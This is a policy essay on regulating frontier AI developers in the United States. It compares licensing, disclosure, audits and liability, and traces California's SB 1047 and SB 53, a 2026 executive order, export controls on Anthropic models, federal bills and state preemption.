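
Testing an open model can't replace testing the closed products that most people use. These products combine a model with filters and other software, so researchers have to test the product itself to learn how it responds to users. Open-source advocates who study closed products need protection from lawsuits and account suspensions as much as safety researchers do, and both groups can ask for it without changing their positions on releasing model weights.

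## Regulating large developers without a licensing system

A safe harbour lets outsiders test a model, but the developer can still release it regardless of what they find. Licensing takes that choice away. Open-source advocates broadly reject licensing, but safety advocates are divided, and several of their organisations have published plans for licences. This disagreement makes a coalition harder to build.

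### The case for asking permission first

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences. At the same hearing Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, asked for a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting incidents.

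Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at AI companies, had set out the reasoning two months earlier in "Frontier AI Regulation". The paper described three difficulties. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without its developer expecting or noticing them. Developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model already in use. Models also spread quickly, because people copy, steal or download them. The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to keep regulators informed, and a way to enforce the standards. Licensing was one option, though the authors acknowledged that it could slow innovation or leave the regulator under the industry's influence.

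The case for licensing rests on how little a regulator can do once a developer has published a dangerous model's weights. If the danger is a new virus, the first clear evidence may be an outbreak. Permitting a release by mistake could kill people, whereas delaying one by mistake would lose the developer some revenue and make its customers wait. Governments already require prior approval for medicines, airliners and nuclear reactors, where the possible harm is usually smaller than the one licensing advocates fear.

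Penalties imposed after the harm are also too weak a deterrent when the damage could exceed what the company is worth. If a developer worth $20 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. The developer can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is only $200 million, a fiftieth as much. Competition makes this worse, because a company that waits for more tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Requiring every company to pass the same test reduces that disadvantage.

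Safety organisations have made proposals based on this reasoning. The Center for AI Policy's permit bill included a fast-track exemption for narrow tools such as self-driving cars. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, proposed separate licences for training, large computing facilities and applications. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, wrote in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that developers of riskier systems should have to get their safety plans approved before training.

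### How a licence could protect the largest firms

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai and a long-standing defender of open models, answered Anderljung's paper within days. In "AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment", he argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model, because nobody knows in advance what people will do with it. He thought developers required to give such a guarantee could be sure of complying only by keeping the full model from the public, which would give the few organisations that still had it enormous power over everyone else. Howard would rather regulate harmful uses.

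Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more practical objection in June 2023. They thought licensing could not stop powerful models from spreading, because the cost of building them was falling and the rules would have to work worldwide. They also expected licensing to leave fewer companies in the market, so that a flaw in one widely used model would affect more people. They wanted governments to assume that attackers would have AI and to strengthen likely targets, such as computer networks.

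Regulatory capture can happen without corruption. An agency that has to judge frontier models needs people who have built them, and most of those people work for the companies that want licences. The agency's tests will probably resemble the ones those companies already run. If complying costs $5 million a year, that is 0.025% of revenue for a firm that earns $20 billion and 10% for one that earns $50 million, so the larger firm can gain from the rule even if it dislikes it.

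Altman's testimony made many critics suspicious for this reason, although he had also asked senators to spare small companies and open-source projects. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. A company may favour licensing while it leads the market, then oppose it when rivals are catching up and approval could delay its releases by months. Drafters therefore can't assume that incumbents will always want licences, even if incumbents are acting out of self-interest.

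A licence that required developers to monitor users or recall a model would, like SB 1047's shutdown duty, amount to a ban on open release. A licence could instead require tests before release, including an attempt to train the safeguards away. Open developers could comply, but their models might fail where closed models with the same abilities would pass. American courts have also not settled whether requiring a licence to publish weights is a restraint on speech.

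In "AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem" (2023), Neel Guha and colleagues doubted that government was ready to run a licensing system. They compared disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, asking whether each would address the harm its supporters wanted to prevent and whether an agency could carry it out. They were cautious about the lighter measures too. A licensing body needs an agreed standard of safety, reliable tests and expert staff, all of which were inadequate in the United States in 2023. Supporters of licensing can answer that this is a reason to build the agency, but the agency needs to be able to measure danger before a legislature requires it to issue licences. Otherwise it will probably approve or delay nearly every application.

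### Safety advocates who ask for less

Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, which does not require developers to get a licence. Their support shows what they were willing to campaign for in California in 2025, but they may still want licences later or from the federal government. It is hard to find a safety organisation that rejects licensing on principle. The documented division is between groups that ask for permits now and groups that focus on duties a legislature might pass.

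Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had refused OpenAI's exit agreement, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, wrote the best-known article by people from both sides, published in *Time* in October 2024. Kokotajlo had supported SB 1047 and Ball had opposed it, but they agreed that frontier developers should tell the public about important new capabilities when they discover them, even in unreleased models. They also agreed that developers should publish the goals and behaviour they try to train into a model, publish their reasons for thinking it safe, and protect whistleblowers.

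None of this requires official approval, so Ball could accept it without conceding that government should control releases. Kokotajlo could see it as a way to gather evidence for stronger rules. Ball was a critic of heavy regulation and did not represent an open-source organisation, so the article is an agreement between two individuals. It is still a useful guide for drafting, because SB 53 later included versions of most of its proposals.

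### From disclosure to approval

The lightest duty is disclosure, which requires a developer to publish its safety plans, test results or a description of the model. Most careful developers have already written much of this, but a company can truthfully disclose a poor plan. Both open-source and AI safety advocates accept disclosure in principle. In July 2023, while the European Union was writing its AI Act, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and others asked for proportionate duties on the developers of large models, with allowance for open-source methods, rather than no duties.

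SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers of open-weight models can comply with this more easily than with a duty to monitor users, because they only have to report incidents they discover. For the same reason, officials will learn less about open models. Mozilla and Hugging Face staff have helped design systems for reporting AI flaws, so open-source advocates are unlikely to object to reporting itself.

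Registration lets a regulator know who is building what. The EU's AI Act gives a company two weeks to notify the European Commission that its model has reached, or will reach, the threshold for systemic risk. SB 53 has no register, so developers decide whether the law applies to them. Safety advocates want registration because officials can't check a training run they don't know about. Open-source advocates are warier. Howard attacked surveillance and licensing together, and a register makes it easier to add a licensing requirement later.

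In an independent audit, an outside party checks whether a developer does what it says. SB 1047 would have required one every year, while SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and disclose the extent of their involvement. Safety groups backed both bills. Audits suit large companies better than volunteer projects, which may lack both the money and the paperwork, so open-source support is likely to depend on the threshold for requiring an audit. The auditor's independence depends on who pays the firm and who can dismiss it.

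Under liability rules, courts decide whether a developer is responsible after harm has occurred. This approach needs no new agency and costs a careful developer little if nothing goes wrong, but a single judgment could bankrupt a small laboratory. The Future of Life Institute called for liability for harm caused by AI in its 2023 letter. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face objected to liability for misuse by others in their letter on SB 1047. A rule that covers only the developer's own conduct, such as hiding a failed test, would be easier for them to accept.

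A licence to train is the heaviest requirement, followed by approval before release. The important drafting choice is whether a developer may proceed if the official does nothing. Under a licence the developer has to wait, whereas if the government only has a power to block, the developer may go ahead unless someone intervenes. Both systems can stop the same dangerous model, but a slow or understaffed agency harms developers under a licence and leaves the public exposed under a blocking power.

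### SB 53's two groups of developers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which pass the 10^26 threshold. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting the revenue of companies that control them or that they control. The law covers both open and closed models because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy.

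Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an old one. According to the text in AGORA, the report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. A model card, the short document that often accompanies an open model, is enough if it contains this information. Frontier developers must also report incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

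Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risk, which test results would lead them to add safeguards, how they secure unreleased weights and how they handle risks from their internal use of a model. They must review the framework every year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version with their reasons within 30 days. Their transparency reports must summarise the risk assessments for each model. They also send the state a confidential summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

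Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. They do not need official approval for the framework, so a company can set itself a weak standard and comply with it. However, the public can read the standard and compare it with other companies' standards.

The section on fines covers only large developers. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Smaller frontier developers also have legal duties, but that section provides no penalty for ignoring them.

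### Four invented developers

| Developer | Training computation | Revenue last year | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit laboratory | 10^24 FLOP | $5 million | Outside the law |
| Start-up | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $50 million | Frontier developer, with the lighter duties |
| Large firm | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | $20 billion | Large frontier developer, with all the duties and fines |
| Company fine-tuning an open model | 10^23 FLOP, added to a model that another firm trained with 3 × 10^26 | $1 billion | Probably outside the law |

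The non-profit is at one hundredth of the threshold, so it could publish its weights, data and code without filing anything. Its revenue is irrelevant because it doesn't meet the first test.

The start-up is a more awkward case because SB 53 does not require it to write a safety framework, even though its model may be as dangerous as the large firm's. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, its training run cost about $280 million, more than five times its revenue, so investors must have paid for most of it. A company that can raise that much could afford to write a framework. Drafters could cover such companies by adding a spending test, as the March 2025 draft did for its reporting channel.

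A $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue for the large firm, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter it, though a public lawsuit over a broken safety promise might.

SB 53's wording leaves some doubt about whether the company that fine-tunes an open model has duties under the law. The law counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, so the modified model is clearly a frontier model. But it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", and this company used only 10^23 operations. The natural reading is that the company has no duties. If a court instead counted the original run against the company, its $1 billion in revenue would put it in the more heavily regulated group. Thousands of firms adapt open models, so open-source advocates have good reason to want the text to settle this point.

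The natural reading also leaves a gap. If one firm trained an open model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second firm added 2 × 10^25, the resulting model would exceed the threshold, but neither firm would have used enough computation to be a frontier developer. A clause could make the second firm responsible when its share of the total exceeds a set fraction, such as a third, which would exempt ordinary fine-tuning. The second firm's share in this example is 18%, so the clause would need a lower fraction to cover it.

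### How thresholds age

A fixed computation threshold becomes less suitable over time, partly because developers learn to get the same performance from less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations when California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 would take about 2.7 × 10^25 by December 2026, and a model trained with that amount would fall outside the law.

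Even before the law passed, a model trained with far less compute than the threshold was already competing with leading American models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, its main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

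As computing gets cheaper, more organisations can afford training runs that reach SB 53's threshold. If the price of an operation halved every two years, a run at the threshold that costs $140 million today would cost $35 million in four years. A rule written for a handful of very rich companies would then start to cover university consortia and open-source laboratories. Open-source advocates will therefore have reason to ask for a higher threshold as prices fall, while safety advocates will have reason to ask for a lower one as methods improve. The two groups could disagree over the law's first revision even though they agreed on the duties it imposes.

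California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must take advice from the open-source community, among others, and prefer definitions that developers can apply before they start training and that outsiders can verify. Only the Legislature can change the numbers. Verification is already difficult. In January 2026, LawAI could name only two frontier developers, probably because most companies don't publish how much computation they use.

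A threshold based on what a model can do would match the danger more closely. But a developer can't be certain whether a model will cross the threshold until it has trained the model, and somebody has to choose the test. The federal government took this approach in 2026 and made the test secret.

### The June 2026 executive order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order directed agencies to develop a classified way to measure AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

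Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, and could give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners. The order says the section does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models.

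Lawyers and analysts disagreed about how much that sentence would matter. Just Security, an online law journal, pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created a licence anyway without a statute authorising it, and the order cited none. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* agreed that the order rejected an "FDA for AI" (the FDA approves medicines in the United States), but added that it also created a government test for dangerous models. Any workable licensing system would need such a test. The order therefore supplied part of what Guha and colleagues had found missing, though only for hacking.

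### Export controls and a delayed release

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power and imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) says that the head of Amazon had reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused because he thought the flaw was too narrow to justify it. Once the controls were in force, Anthropic removed both models from public use everywhere because it had no way to identify foreign users and block only them.

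White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. On 26 June the Commerce Department let about 100 approved American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted all the controls but kept the right to reconsider. By then, Legion LegalTech, a company with developers in Canada, had sued, and four House members from both parties had asked what the legal basis for the controls was.

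OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models widely, but in the same month, at the government's request, it gave them first to a small group of partners and shared the partners' names with officials. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report that the administration approved the full launch on 8 July, twelve days after the limited one.

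### The secret framework and its exemption for open models

The administration finished the framework around the start of August and showed it to a few large companies but did not publish it. The public knows about its treatment of open models only through journalists. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported an exemption for open models in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

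The news came one day after the open letter against restrictions on open-weight models passed 270 signatures. Open-source advocates got the exemption they wanted, though the letter may not have caused it. The administration's wish for American alternatives to Chinese models may have mattered more.

To a safety advocate, the exemption is backwards, because officials review closed models, which a company can still withdraw, but not open ones, which it can't. The exemption is partly defensible because open models trail closed ones in hacking, so reviewing the closed models gives the government early warning of what people will soon be able to download. That works only while the gap lasts, and it doesn't help if an open model has a dangerous ability that the closed ones lack.

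### Whether the federal system works as a licence

Some critics considered the order a form of licensing from the beginning. *What Should Be Done*, published on 26 June 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and treats the events of that month as confirmation. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion in an August article by Adam Conner. He repeated the description in October in the legal publication Lawfare, so the two articles represent one person's opinion.

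Of the two June cases, GPT-5.6 is the better evidence, because OpenAI held back a finished model until officials were satisfied. Anthropic had already released Fable 5, so the export controls were closer to a product recall. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if a safety problem emerged later.

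In the summer of 2026, the system worked much like a licence for the makers of the most capable closed models. Developers of open-weight models don't need permission, and neither do companies whose closed models are less advanced. The system also lacks protections that a decent licensing law would give applicants, such as a published deadline, a statement of reasons and a route of appeal. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says that the government can suspend a company's main product "under criteria the public has never seen". Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, said that the approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself".

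Open-source advocates fear that a formal licence would let officials and large companies shape the market together. An informal licence allows the same thing with less scrutiny. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could approve one company's model while delaying a rival's, or give a political ally early access, without anyone outside knowing.

### How the camps responded

On 9 September, twenty-eight organisations, ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to publish the White House AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology organised the letter. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) argues that a confidential process "disadvantages the work of smaller and open-source labs" and may lead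 to regulatory capture. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, confirmed that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions.

Most of the signatories were digital-rights, consumer and open-government groups, and they used the open-source camp's main argument against licensing. That camp's best-known organisations, Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, did not sign. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, signed, but Encode, the Secure AI Project and the Future of Life Institute did not.

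Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the secrecy and improvisation, not to oversight itself. Its president, Brad Carson, said after the Anthropic episode that ad hoc action in place of clear standards could both lose America its lead and let dangerous technology through. In an August statement, the group compared the framework with bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. Open-source and AI safety advocates could both ask for published criteria even if they disagree about whether a model that fails them should stay off the market, but they have not yet done so together.

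The letter did not succeed. Democrats in Congress were still pressing for the framework in early October, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). A week later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers or who may read it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, has sued to obtain the framework.

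### Auditors and new federal bills

The next federal step was also voluntary. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety practices, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), written for the Center for AI Safety, a safety non-profit. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews. For now, each company is hiring its own auditor. Auditing is a lighter duty than approval, and it could outlast this administration if Congress put it into law.

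Congress has moved towards giving the government stronger powers over AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By early December there were three more detailed proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares for Transformer, an AI policy newsletter. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and allow the government to stop dangerous models.

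Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a true licensing bill because developers of advanced models would need approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and, like MONITOR, leaves testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block them. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

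Whether a bill includes a formal licence is a poor measure of how much control it gives the government. Hashim considers SAFE the strongest of the three bills, although MONITOR is the one with a formal licence. SAFE would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve, and its tests would apply before a company used a model internally as well as before release. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force.

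*Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a proposal that goes much further, the Ban Superintelligence Act, backed by Senator Bernie Sanders and two House Democrats. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on advanced AI and could redefine "advanced" as the technology changed. An open-source laboratory that didn't need a permit one year could therefore need one the next, without any vote in Congress. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years.

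A compromise between these bills and SB 53 could give a regulator some power to stop a dangerous release and still have some chance of open-source support. The law could require tests only above a published threshold, and only of things the developer can measure before release. It could give the regulator 30 days to object, with written reasons and a quick appeal, and let the developer proceed if the regulator did not object. That would protect open developers from delay and from secret criteria. The regulator could still block a model that failed the test, however, and many open-source advocates would oppose the bill for that reason alone.

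## Combining shared provisions with disputed ones in a single bill

Public compute and whistleblower protections usually come in bills that also regulate developers or cancel other laws, so an organisation has to decide whether a provision it likes justifies supporting the whole bill. In California, Senator Scott Wiener combined shared and disputed provisions in two bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. Two members of Congress proposed a much larger package in June 2026.

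### Praise for CalCompute, objections to SB 1047

SB 1047 included CalCompute from its introduction in February 2024. Its sponsors were Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill would have required developers of frontier models to adopt a safety protocol before training. It would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

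Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote to Wiener on 8 August 2024, in a letter that Mozilla published. In the one sentence about CalCompute, they "applaud" it for providing the computing power needed to build AI and for fostering "equitable innovation". Most of the rest of the letter describes what they wanted changed.

Critics thought the central duty was too vague. The bill required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm, but explained only that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Developers also had to identify tests and results that would be enough to provide this assurance for the model and its derivatives. The developer of an open-weight model would have had to choose tests that covered changes other people had not yet made.

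The signatories also criticised the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state agency that could decide from 2027 which models the law covered. They expected start-ups and universities to pass the computing threshold soon, and wanted the law to require the agency to update the threshold regularly, in consultation with the open-source community and others. Finally, they asked for the broader definition of open source.

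None of these objections concerned the computing cluster, CalCompute, which would have been just as useful to the three organisations without the rest of the bill.

### The amendments and the veto

Wiener had already answered some of the criticism in an open letter to AI developers. He and other supporters argued that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and that its shutdown requirement applied only to copies of a model that the developer controlled.

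A week after the three organisations wrote, the Assembly's appropriations committee made larger concessions, several at Anthropic's suggestion. It replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard courts already apply in negligence cases. It removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, leaving a smaller Board of Frontier Models, and restricted the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Someone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would not count as its developer. Wiener said the changes addressed the industry's core concerns.

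The results were mixed for open-source advocates. The new standard of care was much clearer, and the $10 million rule protected small firms that adapt other people's models. But the original developer still had to take reasonable care over those cheap adaptations, and this requirement threatened open release the most.

Mozilla then issued its own statement, thanking Wiener for "many of the positive changes" but objecting that the new board would oversee the thresholds without any statutory duty to update them as AI proved safe. It asked Governor Gavin Newsom to "pursue alternatives". The statement does not mention CalCompute, and including the cluster did not soften Mozilla's position on the bill.

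Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued in his veto message, as quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. Mozilla had a different worry, that the law would cover too many models as computing became cheaper. Both were concerned about innovation, but the veto is poor evidence that the open-source letter persuaded Newsom.

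California's governor can veto individual spending items but has to accept or reject a policy bill as a whole. The veto therefore also stopped CalCompute and the whistleblower clause. Staff at AI companies didn't get special whistleblower protection until a year later, and it covered fewer of them than the vetoed clause would have.

### SB 53 with only the shared provisions

The version of SB 53 that reached the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2025 came close to testing the shared provisions on their own. Wiener had kept CalCompute and whistleblower protection and left out the duties that had caused SB 1047 to fail. The committee listed sixteen supporters and no opponents. Besides the three sponsors, the supporters included Redwood Research, the Center for AI Policy, several other safety organisations, Oakland Privacy and Porn Free Colorado. None of the supporters was an open-source advocate.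 The full Senate later passed the bill 37 to 0.

Open-source advocates who badly wanted these two provisions could easily have endorsed the bill at this point. But nobody was fighting it, and CalCompute came with no money, so an endorsement would have achieved little. An organisation with one or two people working on policy would sensibly have them work on something else.

### The July expansion and the September cuts

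The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto published its final report on 17 June 2025. Wiener used the report to turn SB 53 into a transparency bill that would require developers of the largest models to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. His July text also extended the whistleblower protections to firms that assess risks for a developer and to those firms' employees.

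In July, the Assembly's privacy committee amended the bill to require annual independent audits from 2030 and set a scale of penalties, but it also exempted developers with revenue of $100 million or less. The amendments also addressed an old complaint about SB 1047. Developers would have to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but only if they still controlled it, so open-weight models would be exempt after release.

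Business groups now opposed the bill or demanded amendments, and in early September they got many of them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the concessions in its analysis of 11 September:

| | After the July amendments | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None required |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
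| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who can change the definition of a covered developer | Attorney General | Legislature, after yearly advice from a state department |
| Contractors' whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| CalCompute | Plan by January 2027, if funded | The same |

None of this had changed the provision for CalCompute, a computing cluster, since the spring. In the passages of their letter that the committee reproduced, three trade associations criticised the revenue threshold, the penalties, the reporting rules and the whistleblower clause, but not the cluster. They had no reason to criticise an unfunded plan, whereas the whistleblower clause would have burdened companies and so was worth bargaining over.

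The same associations, which represent large companies, wanted the bill to say that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified, and they specifically mentioned open-source models. Mozilla and its co-signatories had made much the same point in 2024, though the associations presumably had their own reasons for making it.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed its predecessor.

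### Reading the final list of supporters

The committee's final list has 56 entries in support, but Encode appears three times under different names, so the number of separate supporters is at most 54. Five organisations opposed the bill and four opposed it unless amended. Mozilla, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the AI Alliance are not on the list.

All four had publicly objected to SB 1047. SB 53 dropped most of what they had complained about, including the duty to guarantee how a model's derivatives would behave, so they may have seen no reason to fight it. They may also have lacked staff, or ignored a law whose main duties applied only to companies with revenue above $500 million. At most, the register shows that open-source opposition was less visible in the committee's records than it had been around SB 1047, not that the camp supported SB 53.

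CalCompute is even harder to credit with the change, because Wiener removed the disputed duties in the same bill that kept the cluster. Separating the two effects would require a version of SB 53 with the transparency rules but no cluster.

There is limited evidence of which supporters cared about the CalCompute cluster. The University of California, its preferred host, supported SB 53, but the list of supporters gives no reasons. Anthropic also supported the bill, but CalCompute was not among the five features it praised in its letter. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a release from Sen. Scott Wiener's office, quoted eight supporters after the bill passed. Seven talked about risk, transparency or sensible regulation. The eighth, the head of the philanthropic Omidyar Network, said that the bill "democratizes AI", which may have been a reference to CalCompute.

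### Federal whistleblower protection in exchange for state laws

A federal package can also force advocates to give up existing state laws if it includes preemption, a provision that cancels or blocks state laws on the same subject. Opponents of state AI laws have sought preemption repeatedly. The Senate rejected one attempt 99 to 1 in July 2025, and a second was under discussion that December.

On 2 December 2025, the National Whistleblower Center, nine other organisations and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo sent congressional leaders a letter, available as Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). They strongly supported the AI Whistleblower Protection Act but said that Congress must never trade it for preemption.

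Much of the signatories' argument follows from the fact that a law protecting reports of illegal conduct covers less when fewer things are illegal. If Congress cancelled state AI rules without replacing them, employees would keep the right to report violations, but there would be fewer violations to report. They added that preemption would eliminate SB 53's protection for people who report catastrophic dangers that break no law.

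The signatories overstated the loss in places. A ban on AI-specific laws would not automatically cancel a state's ordinary labour law, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act itself protects employees who report dangers. An employee in a state with no AI law would gain from the exchange. But they were right that the value of the federal clause depends on its wording and on which other laws survive, and the next proposal showed how much the wording could change.

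### The Great American AI Act draft

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which combines an unusual number of measures. It would give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. It also has titles on the workforce, cybersecurity and research, with sections on NAIRR and on support for people who maintain critical open-source software. None of its section headings mentions a safe harbour for outside researchers.

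The draft's frontier rules resemble SB 53 but add regular outside audits. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, traces the audits to an Illinois bill and suggests the draft would make the states' approach national. The draft would require licences for auditors but not for developers.

In return, for three years no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." States could still apply general laws and regulate what happens once a model is in use. The ban is much wider than the federal duties, which apply only to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations and have revenue above $50 million. Because the ban covers "any" model, it would also protect the developer of a small model that no federal rule covered.

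DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office preferred to say that Congress would "federalize" them, but the draft does not distinguish federalizing from preempting, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. Her office argued that transparency, auditing and whistleblower standards belong at the federal level, and that state attorneys general could still enforce them.

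### What happened to the whistleblower clause

The draft takes most of its whistleblower section from the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, including double back pay and coverage of contractors. But it narrows the most important definition, "AI violation", to breaches of federal law related to AI. It drops the standalone bill's separate grounds for reporting a danger to the public or a security lapse that could allow theft.

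Suppose an engineer responsible for catastrophic risks at a California AI lab finds that an unreleased model can help design a pathogen. The engineer warns managers, who ignore it, though the company has broken no law. Today SB 53 protects the engineer for reporting the danger to the Attorney General. If the draft became law, the company could argue that it overrode that protection and that the federal clause didn't apply, because there was no violation.

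The engineer's one good reply would be that the draft also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the federal civil service law, one of which covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. But Congress wrote that law for government employees, so a court would have to decide how far it protects somebody at a private company. Relying on the cross-reference would be a serious risk for the engineer. A drafter could remove the doubt by putting the danger ground back into the definition.

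The package also strengthens the whistleblower clause, because its transparency rules would make it a breach of federal law for a large developer to ignore its own safety framework. Staff could then report that breach, as they can under SB 53. This is a practical reason to put whistleblower protection and transparency rules in the same bill. A similar reason is harder to find for public compute, which would work equally well in its own bill.

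That benefit would be temporary. The transparency rules, the audits and the ban on state laws would each expire after three years, but the whistleblower section would not, so staff would keep their right to report breaches after many of the duties had ended. The audits would also start later than the ban, because a large developer would have up to a year to hire its first auditor. It would then need an audit every six months, which allows about four before the section expires.

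Since each section has its own expiry clause, a later Congress could renew the ban on state laws and let the federal duties lapse. A better draft would end the ban automatically if the duties lapsed.

### Responses to the draft

On 18 June, more than 130 signatories to Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) asked Congress to reject the entire bill. They agreed that federal standards, training and transparency were worthwhile, but called preemption the heart of the proposal and said "the rest is wrapping". They argued that Congress could pass the worthwhile provisions at any time without also banning state laws.

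They also criticized the distinction between developing a model and using it. If a state forbids chatbots from helping with biological weapons, a company may have to retrain its model to comply, and could then claim the state was regulating development. The draft explicitly protects state laws on the use of AI, which gives states a strong defence. But a state attorney general with a small budget might avoid a case that would take years to win.

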